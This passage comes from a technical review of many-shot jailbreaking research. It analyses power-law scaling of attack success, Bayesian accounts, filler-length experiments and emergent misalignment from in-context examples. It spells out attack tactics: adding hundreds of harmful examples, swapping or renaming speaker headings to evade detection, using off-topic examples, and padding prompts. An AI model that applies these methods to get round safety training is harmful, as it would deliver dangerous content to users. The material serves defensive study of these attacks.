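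A fair test of position would compare the same refusal placed before the user's text and after it, with nothing else changed. Chen and colleagues compare SafeEnd with ICD as a baseline, but this doesn't isolate the effect of position if the two defenses use different refusals. They took SafeEnd's refusal, which they describe as universally optimized, from earlier work on repairing a model's safety with a single training example.

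### The cost to harmless requests

The refusal examples that ICD adds to a prompt are still there when a user asks for something harmless. Wei and colleagues claim that ICD, unlike filters, doesn't cause a model to reject harmless requests, and they cite GLUE and MT-Bench scores as evidence. Those tests mostly contain requests that nobody would think of refusing, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, so they would reveal a general decline in performance but not excessive caution. Mistaken refusals are more likely with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

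XSTest and OKTest include harmless questions that look harmful, to test whether a model wrongly refuses them. Chen and colleagues used both to evaluate SafeEnd, which needs this check more than most defenses do because its final exchange is always a refusal, placed between the user's question and the reply. Good scores on mathematics or long documents, like good scores on GLUE, don't show whether the model refuses such questions.

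Huang and colleagues' results give some idea of the trade-off between safety and helpfulness in base models, though they tested adding written rules, not refusals. Adding URIAL's system text to its examples and headings raised the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score from 4.75 to 4.97 and lowered its helpfulness score on ordinary requests from 4.29 to 4.05. Both scores rose slightly for the 70-billion-parameter model.

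Even a small increase in mistaken refusals can outweigh the benefit of a safety prompt, because most users aren't attackers. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and the prompt cuts the attack success rate from 60% to 4%, it prevents about one harmful answer in every 1,800 requests. If it also makes the model refuse 1% more of the harmless requests, it turns away about 18 honest users for each harmful answer it prevents. Whether that is worth it depends on how much damage the harmful answer could do.

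## Hundreds of harmful examples and the power law, 2024

Wei and colleagues used at most 20 harmful examples. At the start of 2023, a typical language model could read about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A year later, some could read a million or more. Anil and colleagues used the extra room for many-shot jailbreaking, the same attack with up to 256 harmful examples. They briefed other developers privately and published their results in April 2024. The attack grew stronger as they added examples, following a predictable curve called a power law. This curve can be used to estimate how many examples an attacker needs and how much a defense helps.

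### From 5 examples to 256

Anil and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0. Each prompt contained an invented dialogue in which an assistant goes along with one request after another, followed by the request the attacker wanted answered. They tested three kinds of behavior:

- **Harmful requests.** They generated about 10,000 questions in four categories. Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about a dozen labeled examples, sorted the replies into refusals and potentially harmful answers. It matched human labels about 98% of the time on a set of 2,000 replies.
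- **Malevolent personality.** Yes-or-no questions tested for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. In the examples, the assistant answers as a person with that trait would.
- **Insults.** In the "opportunities to insult" test, the assistant in the examples abuses people for asking about subjects such as Cantonese opera.

According to Anil and colleagues, the attack on Claude 2.0 doesn't work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. The success rates they report for harmful requests rise more gradually than this suggests.

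| Harmful examples | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

With four examples the attack almost never worked, and with 205 it still failed on most of the violent or hateful requests. Success rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. Insults were much easier to elicit, with the success rate passing 50% at around 8 examples and 90% at 256.

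For the personality questions, Anil and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough for all five models to give the psychopathic answer nearly every time. This was the least demanding of the tests, because it required only a one-word answer rather than a page of harmful instructions.

Some of the team repeated the attack with separate code on 200 requests from HarmBench, using GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for PAIR, the best earlier attack in the benchmark's published results. Combining the examples with other jailbreaks raised the rate to around 40%.

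*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that a confused model may repeat harmful text from the hundreds of exchanges in its prompt without answering the new request. A judge that only looks for harmful content would count this as a successful attack, so the study used a score meant to reflect whether a reply answers the request. With this score, harmfulness for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still climbed sharply between 8 and 32 examples, then leveled off. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), more examples also raised success rates on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5.

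### The law and its parameters

Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful replies. Averaged over many requests, it followed

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{NLL}] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

where *n* is the number of harmful examples. Each of the other symbols describes one feature of the curve:

- *C* sets how high the curve starts. With one example, the NLL is *C* + *K*.
- α sets how fast the NLL falls. Doubling the number of examples divides the part above *K* by 2 to the power α.
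- *K* is the floor that the NLL approaches as the number of examples grows without limit. If *K* is 2, the typical probability of the harmful reply never rises above about 14%.

When *K* is zero, taking logarithms gives

$$\log \mathrm{NLL} = \log C - \alpha\log n$$

This is a straight line on a log-log plot, with intercept log *C* and slope −α. A positive *K* makes the line flatten on the right.

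Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as the likelihood of a harmful reply when the prompt contains no examples. Strictly, the intercept corresponds to a prompt with one example, because the formula gives an infinite NLL at *n* = 0.

Suppose an attacker wants to bring the NLL of a harmful reply down to 1, a probability of about 37%. With *K* = 0, this takes *C* to the power 1/α examples. The last column of the table assumes 300 tokens per example, roughly the length of those in Anil and colleagues' longest attacks.

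| *C* | α | Examples needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 400 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 3 million |

Doubling *C* makes the attack four times as long. Halving α squares the number of examples needed, which makes the attack too long for a model with a million-token context window. A defense that changed only *C* would have to raise it tenfold to require as many examples.

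Small tests can miss this difference. The models in the first and last rows both have an NLL of 10 with one example, so a tester who stopped there would consider them equally safe, although one needs 100 times as many examples as the other.

Attackers can also undo a higher intercept more easily than a flatter slope. Anil and colleagues combined their examples with another jailbreak, which exploits the conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The combination raised the success rate at every prompt length they tried. If such a trick halved *C* in the table's first row, the attacker would need only 25 examples. A defense that brought α close to zero would make extra examples nearly useless. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, ordinary safety training mainly changed the intercept, though later researchers flattened the slope.

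### From NLL to success rates

Anil and colleagues propose using the power law to forecast how long a prompt must be for an attack to succeed. The forecast is fairly direct for yes-or-no answers but harder for long ones. In their plot for the four categories of harmful request, the NLL lies between roughly 400 and 560, because the replies are long and every token adds to the total. The model would practically never write a reply with an NLL of 400 word for word. Yet with 205 examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers in its own words to most of the deception requests.

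The slopes are also very shallow. If *K* were zero, a fall from 560 to 400 between 1 and 64 examples would give an α of only about 0.08. Most of the total probably reflects arbitrary choices of wording, which the examples do little to determine. If a refusal depends mainly on a few early tokens, as Lin and colleagues' results suggest, a small drop in the total could hide a large change in whether the model complies.

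A tester can deal with this by measuring both quantities on the same model and finding the NLL at which harmful answers start to appear. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, and estimated that jailbreaks on one set of harmful requests begin when the NLL falls to around 1 per token. They also found the power law in this model, using up to 48 examples from several datasets. Their study is a useful check because anyone can download the model, but it is not fully independent because Panickssery also worked on the original paper.

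### Larger models

Anil and colleagues compared models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger models generally needed fewer examples and had a larger α, so each doubling of the examples helped the attacker more. This is worrying because larger models also tend to contain more information that an attacker could use.

However, part of the difference in slope could come from the floor *K*. If two models both have *C* = 10 and α = 0.5, but *K* is 0 for the first and 2 for the second, then between 1 and 100 examples the NLL falls from 10 to 1 in the first and from 12 to 3 in the second. A straight line through each pair of points on a log-log plot has a slope of −0.5 for the first model and −0.3 for the second, although α is the same. A small model with a high floor can therefore appear to learn more slowly than it does.

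Anil and colleagues found something like this on two harmless tasks: TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and the math problems in GSM8K. They used an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters and fitted

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n,N) = C_n\left(1+\frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha_n} + C_N\left(1+\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha_N}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and the remaining symbols are fitted constants. The exponent for examples, α*ₙ*, is the same at every size. A larger model only lowers the second term, which acts as the floor. This formula fitted both tasks well but failed on the psychopathy questions. Whether size changes the speed of learning or just the floor thus seems to depend on the task.

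### Examples on a different topic

Some attackers want information they don't have, so they can't write realistic examples on the same topic. To test whether examples on other topics would work, Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0 with requests about deception. Examples taken only from the discrimination category failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as a set that included deception.

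When the researchers repeated the test with each category as the target, the mismatch usually weakened the attack, but its success rate still rose steadily with the number of examples. On HarmBench, examples from the same category as the request helped most when there were few of them.

The idea of competing sources could explain this. A hundred replies on many harmful topics are better evidence of a writer who answers anything than a hundred bigoted replies, which could come from a writer who is bigoted but wouldn't help with a fraud. Blocking examples on one especially dangerous topic won't be enough to defend a model that still learns from varied examples on other topics.

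### Different headings

A chat service could look for attacks by searching a user's message for the headings that mark who is speaking. Anil and colleagues tried to get around this on the insult questions by swapping the user's and assistant's headings, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". The intercept moved substantially, but the slope hardly changed. The unusual headings seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training hadn't included prompts like that.

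They also looked at how Claude 2.0 processes unfamiliar speaker headings. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations at the user's heading and at the assistant's across 1,000 ordinary conversations. They then replaced the headings with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the activations at these words came to resemble those at the original headings, even when the assistant spoke first. The model evidently learns from the prompt which word stands for which speaker.

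Ackerman and Panickssery got a result less favorable to the attacker. They assumed that a service strips its official role markers from users' messages, so the attacker has to invent substitutes. With 48 examples and invented markers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resisted the attack on three of their four datasets. On insults, the slope was the same with either kind of marker, which agrees with Anil and colleagues' conclusion about format. But on all three sets of harmful requests, the slope was shallower with invented markers. The earlier conclusion may therefore not extend beyond insults, the only behavior on which Anil and colleagues tested it.

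### The same law on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues also found power laws on six datasets unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic puzzles and commonsense questions. They suggest that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as in-context learning. If so, it would be hard to remove, because weakening the effect of harmful examples could also weaken the effect of the harmless ones people use in long prompts for legitimate work. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports significant gains on a wide variety of tasks from using hundreds or thousands of examples instead of a few.

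Curves of the same shape are only modest evidence for a shared mechanism. Many unrelated processes produce power laws, and a formula with three adjustable parameters can fit many smoothly falling curves. The harmless tests also used the base model behind Claude 2.0, while the jailbreak tests used the chat model. It would be stronger evidence if disabling the parts of one model that drive jailbreaking also lowered its performance on harmless examples.

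Even if the attack and ordinary learning from examples share a mechanism, a model could learn from examples in general while treating harmful ones as a reason for caution. Ackerman and Panickssery trained a model to resist the attack without losing its ability to learn a harmless pattern from examples, which suggests that the two can be separated at least partly.

### The puzzle for the two-source model

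The power law is surprising if a model simply weighs a harmful source against a safe one. Under Wei and colleagues' assumptions, where λ is the harmful source's initial share and each example shifts the log-odds by Δ, the safe source's share after *n* harmful examples is

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}e^{n\Delta}} \approx \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,e^{-n\Delta}$$

once the harmful source dominates. The NLL then approaches its floor geometrically, meaning that each example removes a fixed fraction of what remains. Under a power law, a fixed fraction disappears only with each doubling of the examples. The two curves below both fall from 10 to 5 between one and four examples, with a floor of zero.

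| Harmful examples | Power law, α = 0.5 | Geometric fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 1.25 | 0.000005 |

The success rates on Claude 2.0 give the same impression. Between 16 and 32 examples, the rate on deception requests rose from 5.9% to 18.4%, a gain of 1.3 in log-odds. The rate reached 51% at 128 examples, but it would have reached 99.8% if every later example had added as much. Going from 32 to 64 examples added 0.9 in log-odds, and going from 64 to 128 added 0.6, so each example in that last range added on average about a ninth as much as each one between 16 and 32.

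The model fits the data better if later examples carry less evidence, as they would if the sources depended on earlier text. If the *n*th example shifts the log-odds by *c*/*n* for some constant *c*, the total shift grows roughly as *c* ln *n*. The safe source's share then falls in proportion to

$$e^{-c\ln n} = n^{-c}$$

This is a power law. Dai and Patel's regression, in which log-odds depend on the logarithm of the number of examples, gives the same kind of curve.

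Averaging can also produce a power law. Suppose the NLL falls geometrically for every request, but much faster for some than for others. After many examples, the average consists mostly of the slow requests. If the rates Δ have weights proportional to Δ to the power α − 1, the average is exactly a power law:

$$\int_0^\infty \Delta^{\alpha-1}e^{-n\Delta}\,d\Delta = \Gamma(\alpha)\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Here Γ(α) doesn't depend on *n*. If averaging is responsible for the power law, the NLL for each request should fall geometrically, and the power law should appear only in the average.

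### A power law from attention

Anil and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve competing sources. These language models use attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives each earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average of the tokens' information. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier appearance of the current token and copies what came after it, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence.

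Their simplified model works in three steps. The early layers collect the information from each example at its last token. One attention head then averages this information over all the examples:

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Here *vᵢ* is the information the head extracts from example *i*. The remaining layers combine the average with the final question to produce a reply. In a prompt that pairs objects with their colors, the average might represent the task of naming a color.

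With few examples, the average depends heavily on which ones the prompt contains. Its typical error shrinks as 1/√*n*. Errors in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation, so the remaining gap between the expected success rate and its limit comes from the squared error, which shrinks as 1/*n*. The success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with exponent −1, and so does the NLL, provided the limit isn't zero.

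They also describe a second route to the same exponent. Attention heads usually give some weight to a special token at the start of the prompt. If that token gets *b* times as much weight as each example, its share is

$$\frac{b}{n+b}$$

With *b* = 1, the start token's share is 50% after one example, 9% after ten and 1% after a hundred. As that share falls, the head's output approaches a value determined by the examples.

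Neither version fits the measurements well. Both predict α = 1 for every model and task, but Anil and colleagues found that α varied with model size on many tasks. The shallow curves for harmful requests could have α = 1 only if the floor made up nearly all of the NLL. The averaging argument also doesn't guarantee that more examples help the attacker. Depending on how the later layers respond, the success rate could rise or fall toward its limit as examples are added. Anil and colleagues left tests of both mechanisms for future work, so the mechanisms are best read as demonstrations that attention can produce a power law.

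### The Bayesian formula

The main rival to the power law is the two-source formula that Arora and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, with initial shares ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ and reply probabilities *P*⁺ and *P*⁻. After *n* examples, the model gives the reply a probability of

$$p_n=\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{\kappa n+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{\kappa n+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{\kappa n}+\rho^-(P^-)^{\kappa n}}$$

κ is their efficiency coefficient, renamed to distinguish it from the floor *K*. When κ is 1, each example counts as one full update. Each example multiplies the odds of the rival source by the constant factor (*P*⁻/*P*⁺) to the power κ. Under this formula, the odds therefore fall geometrically, which the power law seems to rule out.

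They compared it with the power law and two curves that also level off when there are few examples. These were Anil and colleagues' bounded power law, which replaces *n* with 1 + *n*/*n*_c, where *n*_c is another fitted constant, and an S-shaped logistic curve in the logarithm of *n*. They tested the formulas on small models trained on artificial text from five sources, as in Xie and colleagues' experiments, and on seven Gemma and Llama chat models. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average probability. The last column averages their separate results for harmful examples across the seven chat models.

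| Formula | Small models, whole curve | Small models, forecast from first 5% | Chat models, all tasks | Chat models, harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% | 66% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% | 64% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% | 62% |
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% | 62% |

The Bayesian formula did best at forecasting the rest of the curve from its first 5%, which would help a tester who can use only short prompts. But its advantage over the power law disappeared when the forecasts were based on the first 10%, and the test used artificial text that really did come from a few separate sources.

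On the chat models, most of the differences were not statistically significant. All four formulas did badly on harmful examples, though some of the error may be random variation that no smooth curve could match. The Bayesian formula's small lead over the power law on harmful examples comes mostly from one model, Gemma 7B. Without that model, their errors are 65% and 66%.

This comparison also provides little evidence about the puzzle, because Arora and colleagues measured errors in probability, not in NLL. When a reply's probability rises from 99% to 99.9%, its NLL falls tenfold, but the probability changes by less than one percentage point. A formula can therefore fit the probabilities well but fit the NLL badly after many examples, where a geometric fall and a power law differ most. Anil and colleagues' log-log plots cover that range, and the results for all five models formed a straight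 line once the prompt had enough examples. This favors a power law over a fixed amount of evidence per example, although Anil and colleagues didn't formally test the two against each other.

Arora and colleagues argue that the attention model can't be the mechanism because it predicts a pure power law, while curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. Their significance tests provide little support for that difference in fit. The objection also doesn't apply to the start-token version, whose share, *b*/(*n* + *b*), equals 1 with no examples and has exactly the form of a bounded power law with an exponent of −1.

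The fitted values of κ were far below what simple Bayesian updating would predict. For harmful examples, κ was 0.035 in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.015 in the base version, so each example counted for about 1/29 of a full update in the chat model and 1/67 in the base model. An ideal Bayesian learner should have gained more than one update from each example, because each contained a whole request and reply, while Arora and colleagues measured only the probability of a fixed opening phrase.

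The fits also complicate the conclusion that safety training lowers only the initial share of harmful behavior. The fitted probability of the harmful opening under its own source, which is the limit the model approaches, was 39% in the chat version and 85% in the base version, so by this measure training lowered the limit too. But the chat model may also have complied using different wording, which the measurement would miss.

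The formulas give different estimates of how much a defender gains by making harmful replies rarer at the start. In the earlier two-source example, cutting the harmful source's initial share from 1% to 0.01% raised the number of examples needed from 8 to 13, and another hundredfold cut would add about five more. Under the power law, each doubling of *C* multiplies the number of examples by a constant factor, which is four when α is 0.5.

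## Whether the examples or the length does the work, from 2025

When Anil and colleagues went from 4 harmful examples to 205, the prompt also grew to nearly 70,000 tokens. The examples may have given the model a pattern to continue, as the Bayesian account holds, or the length alone may have weakened its refusals. Since 2025, researchers have tried to separate these explanations by filling long prompts with harmless text and by presenting the same harmful text in different ways.

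### Filling the prompt with something else

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested chat versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, open models from 2024, on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained an instruction, filler and one of 50 clearly harmful requests. The filler could be harmful examples, ordinary questions and answers, a single exchange repeated many times, essays by the programmer Paul Graham, or Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. GPT-4o judged the responses.

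In most of the experiments, the instruction was itself a jailbreak that told the model its restrictions no longer applied. The table gives success rates with this jailbreak. Every prompt was close to 128,000 tokens long, except in the first row.

| Filler | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| 512 harmful examples | 85% | 0% | 87% | 14% |
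| 512 harmless examples | 33% | 2% | 71% | 4% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 85% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| Essays | 15% | 0% | 68% | 16% |
| Lorem Ipsum prose | 95% | 5% | 18% | 27% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that an attack doesn't need harmful content and that length is the main factor. The first conclusion is well supported, since meaningless text worked better on Llama-3.1-70B than 512 harmful examples did. The second is too strong, because the full prompts were all about the same length, yet the success rate for Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 15% to 95%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the override worked better with no filler than with any of the long fillers in the table.

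They also varied the length of the harmful examples, so that 128, 512 or 2,048 of them filled the same space. The success rates for Llama-3.1-70B were 88%, 85% and 80%, which suggests that the number of examples matters little. But all three prompts contained about the same amount of harmful text. In Xie and colleagues' theory, longer examples carry more evidence, so the theory could also explain the similar rates.

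Some of the largest effects appeared in short prompts. After the override, a single harmless exchange of about 250 tokens raised the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-70B from 3% to 83%, while a single harmful one raised it to 47%. With more harmful examples, the rate fell to 0% at 16 and was still only 4% at 256, before rising to 85% at 512. Perhaps a few harmful examples help the model recognize the final request as harmful, while a harmless exchange makes the conversation look ordinary.

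### The same test without the override

Kim and colleagues also tested the harmful examples with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, which is closer to the many-shot jailbreaking that Anil and colleagues studied.

| Harmful examples | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 128 | 6% | 0% | 1.6% | 2% | 0% |
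| 256 | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 512 | 78% | 0% | 92% | 22% | 4% |

The attack mostly failed until the prompt approached the 128,000-token limit, and then it succeeded on only some of the models. The researchers would have needed to repeat the test with harmless filler and the same ordinary instruction to find out whether the examples or the length caused these late successes. All of their filler experiments used the override, so they show that filler can make a jailbreak more effective, but not that it can overcome refusals on its own.

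The zeros for Llama-3.1-8B are surprising because other researchers got the same model to comply using far fewer harmful examples. The cause may be that Kim and colleagues marked the speakers with the plain words "User" and "Assistant". In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, markers other than the official ones weakened the attack on this model. If the plain labels did the same here, the experiment understates the effect of harmful examples.

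The judge, GPT-4o, is another source of doubt. It identified harmful replies with 96% accuracy on 500 samples from existing datasets, but those samples may not resemble what a model writes after 128,000 tokens of filler. It also had only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", so it couldn't mark a reply as confused.

### What the filler results mean for the Bayesian account

In the two-source model, Lorem Ipsum should have no effect, because a careful assistant and a harmful one are equally likely to have written it. Adding harmful examples should also never lower the success rate. Both predictions failed for Kim and colleagues' chat models, so these models can't just be weighing a harmful source against a safe one.

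Llama-3.1-8B behaved more as the theory predicts before its chat training. When Kim and colleagues tested this base model, harmful examples made it more likely to give harmful answers, while harmless examples did not. In the chat version, harmful examples had less effect and harmless ones had more. One reading is that the Bayesian account describes what a model learns from predicting text, and that chat training adds a tendency to refuse that also depends on how familiar the prompt looks. This comparison covers only one model and relies on the same two-verdict judge.

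The experiments also weaken one kind of evidence for the 2024 power law. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the NLL of harmful replies fell steadily as the number of examples grew, while the success rate stayed near zero. Kim and colleagues point out that NLL tends to fall as a prompt gets longer anyway. A falling NLL therefore doesn't show that an attack is about to succeed.

### Length with no examples at all

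Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested length without any override or harmful examples. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that a model carries out in several steps with simulated tools, such as a search engine, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to most of the prompts. With random tokens after the task, the models' refusal rates moved in different directions:

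- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. The paper's abstract puts the final rate at about 10%, while its results section describes a fall by half.
- GPT-5 refused at a consistently high rate.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at first, then more as the prompt neared the model's maximum length.

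Long prompts clearly disrupted these models but didn't consistently help an attacker, and fewer refusals did not necessarily mean more harm. Grok 4 Fast's performance dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and by 200,000 it could no longer complete even the harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so its extra refusals may have been part of the same decline. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

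Filler could help an attack by making the harmful part a smaller share of the prompt. *LongGuard* (2026) distinguishes the effect of this dilution from that of length in guard models, separate programs that check text for harmful content. When harmless text surrounded an unsafe passage, the guards' detection rate fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. When the unsafe passage was repeated to fill the same space, the rate fell only from about 85% to 68%, so dilution reduced detection more than length did. If refusals in chat models work similarly, harmful examples have a disadvantage as filler because they keep the share of harmful text high. That would fit the results for Llama-3.1-70B at medium lengths, where essays and harmless exchanges worked much better than harmful examples.

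### Eight examples of bad advice

The strongest evidence that content matters comes from short prompts and harmless questions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The effect disappeared when the training data gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on security. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues found that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without training. They attribute this effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

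Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether reading the bad advice is enough or whether the model must see it as an assistant's behavior. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight reckless answers about money or extreme sports and then asked 64 other questions, on topics from philosophy to personal problems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the replies, and a coherent reply with an alignment score below 30 out of 100 counted as misaligned. These are the rates for one set of eight financial answers:

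| How the prompt presented the eight answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers to continue | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as bad examples | 0% |
| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| The documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

Across ten different sets of financial answers, the rate was 30.6% with examples and 0.6% with documents. The gap was almost as large on the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, health and crime. Asked about isolation after moving abroad, for instance, the model given bad examples recommended cutting off the person's social support. People who rated 320 of the replies without knowing which prompt had produced them found the same gap.

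Length can't explain these results. A prompt with eight short answers isn't long, and the documents contained the same advice word for word. With financial advice, the gap between examples and documents was largest at two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts, where Gemini refused more often. The instruction to continue wasn't harmful in itself either, because it produced no misaligned replies when the eight answers were the same length but gave sensible advice.

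The Bayesian account fits this experiment well. Bad advice is evidence about how an assistant will reply next if it appears as the assistant's earlier replies, but it is mainly evidence about the document if it appears in one. Liu and colleagues note that plain obedience would also explain why the instruction to continue had such a large effect. But in another test, on questions chosen to bring out bad traits, the share of misaligned replies was 51 to 68 percentage points higher with the examples than with the documents in each of four layouts, none of which asked for imitation.

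These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues', because the two studies measured different things. Gemini had no reason to refuse a question about moving abroad, so the examples only had to change what kind of answer it gave. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the model had a strong tendency to refuse, and anything that disrupted it could raise the success rate. A many-shot attack may both change the kind of answer and disrupt refusal, and the balance probably depends on the model.

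### Gradual or abrupt change

If harmful examples act as evidence, a model's behavior should change in a predictable way as they accumulate. Bigelow and colleagues' persona tests showed an S-shaped curve. The probability of the persona's answer barely moved at first, then rose quickly and leveled off, all within 128 examples. In their formula, the number of examples at which the two answers become equally likely is

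$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here *b* is the log-odds of the persona's answer before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is the rate at which further examples lose their effect.

Suppose *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The probability of the persona's answer is about 2% after 4 examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. The log-odds rise smoothly, but someone watching the answers would see a fairly sudden change. If something else in the prompt raised *b* from −6 to −3, the probability would reach 50% after 9 examples instead of 36.

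Bigelow and colleagues moved *b* by activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations. Their predictions of the halfway point then had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed values. This supports the idea that evidence accumulates gradually even when behavior changes abruptly. However, they fitted the formula to averages over many questions, and individual answers may change more sharply. They also tested only small chat models, and their yes-or-no task didn't involve overcoming a refusal to write something harmful.

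The formula can't explain every sudden change. It allows each doubling of the number of examples to add at most twice as much to the log-odds as the previous doubling did. In Kim and colleagues' test with the ordinary instruction, Qwen2.5-7B's log-odds rose by 1.9 between 128 and 256 examples and by 4.6 between 256 and 512, which is close to that limit. Llama-3.1-70B's fell by 0.4 and then rose by 4.4 over the same intervals. That jump more likely reflects a breakdown near the model's maximum prompt length than steadily accumulating evidence.

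### Where current models stand

Among newer models, Liu and colleagues found that bad examples affected Grok 4.1 and Gemini, but they saw no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Several smaller open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, often because they refused or became incoherent. Instructing Gemini in a system message to treat the supplied text as untrusted evidence cut its misalignment rate from 40–56% to zero, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this defense against attacks optimized to defeat it.

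GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may still be vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, since we can't infer from a model's resistance to eight pieces of bad advice how it would respond to a harmful request after hundreds of harmful answers. The study of multimodal jailbreaks mentioned earlier found that more examples still raised success rates on GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5. In Dai and Patel's study, however, GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied even after 128 harmful examples.

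Other recent evaluations measure related risks. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests 15 frontier models on contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, but these contain scattered fragments of a harmful request that the model has to piece together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, but this general judgment doesn't show how often attacks succeed at a given number of harmful examples.

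Long conversations remain a problem even when nobody inserts invented examples. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% in the opening turns to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. After 30 to 40 levels, an automated classifier rated at least half of the attacker's messages safe for much of the remaining conversation, yet the assistant's replies did not become correspondingly safer. Its earlier unsafe replies were still in the prompt and may have acted as harmful examples, as Gopher's insults may have done in 2022. But a message that looks safe can still serve a harmful aim indirectly, so the experiment doesn't prove that the earlier replies were responsible.

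## Turning a chat into another kind of document, 2022–2026

In Liu and colleagues' tests, eight pieces of bad advice changed Gemini's behavior when they appeared as an assistant's replies, but had almost no effect when they appeared as documents to consult. The form of a prompt can matter as much as its content. An attacker can use this against a safety prompt through document framing, which means presenting the prompt as another kind of text, where harmful content would be expected. The attacker may not need to include any harmful examples.

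### A chat as one kind of text among many

Conversations with a careful assistant are only a small part of the text a base model learns from, which also includes novels, forum threads, manuals and news stories. Headings, layout and tone help the model infer which kind of document it is continuing. In the Bayesian account, a safety prompt works by making a chat with a careful assistant by far the most probable kind, and text that suggests another kind lowers that probability.

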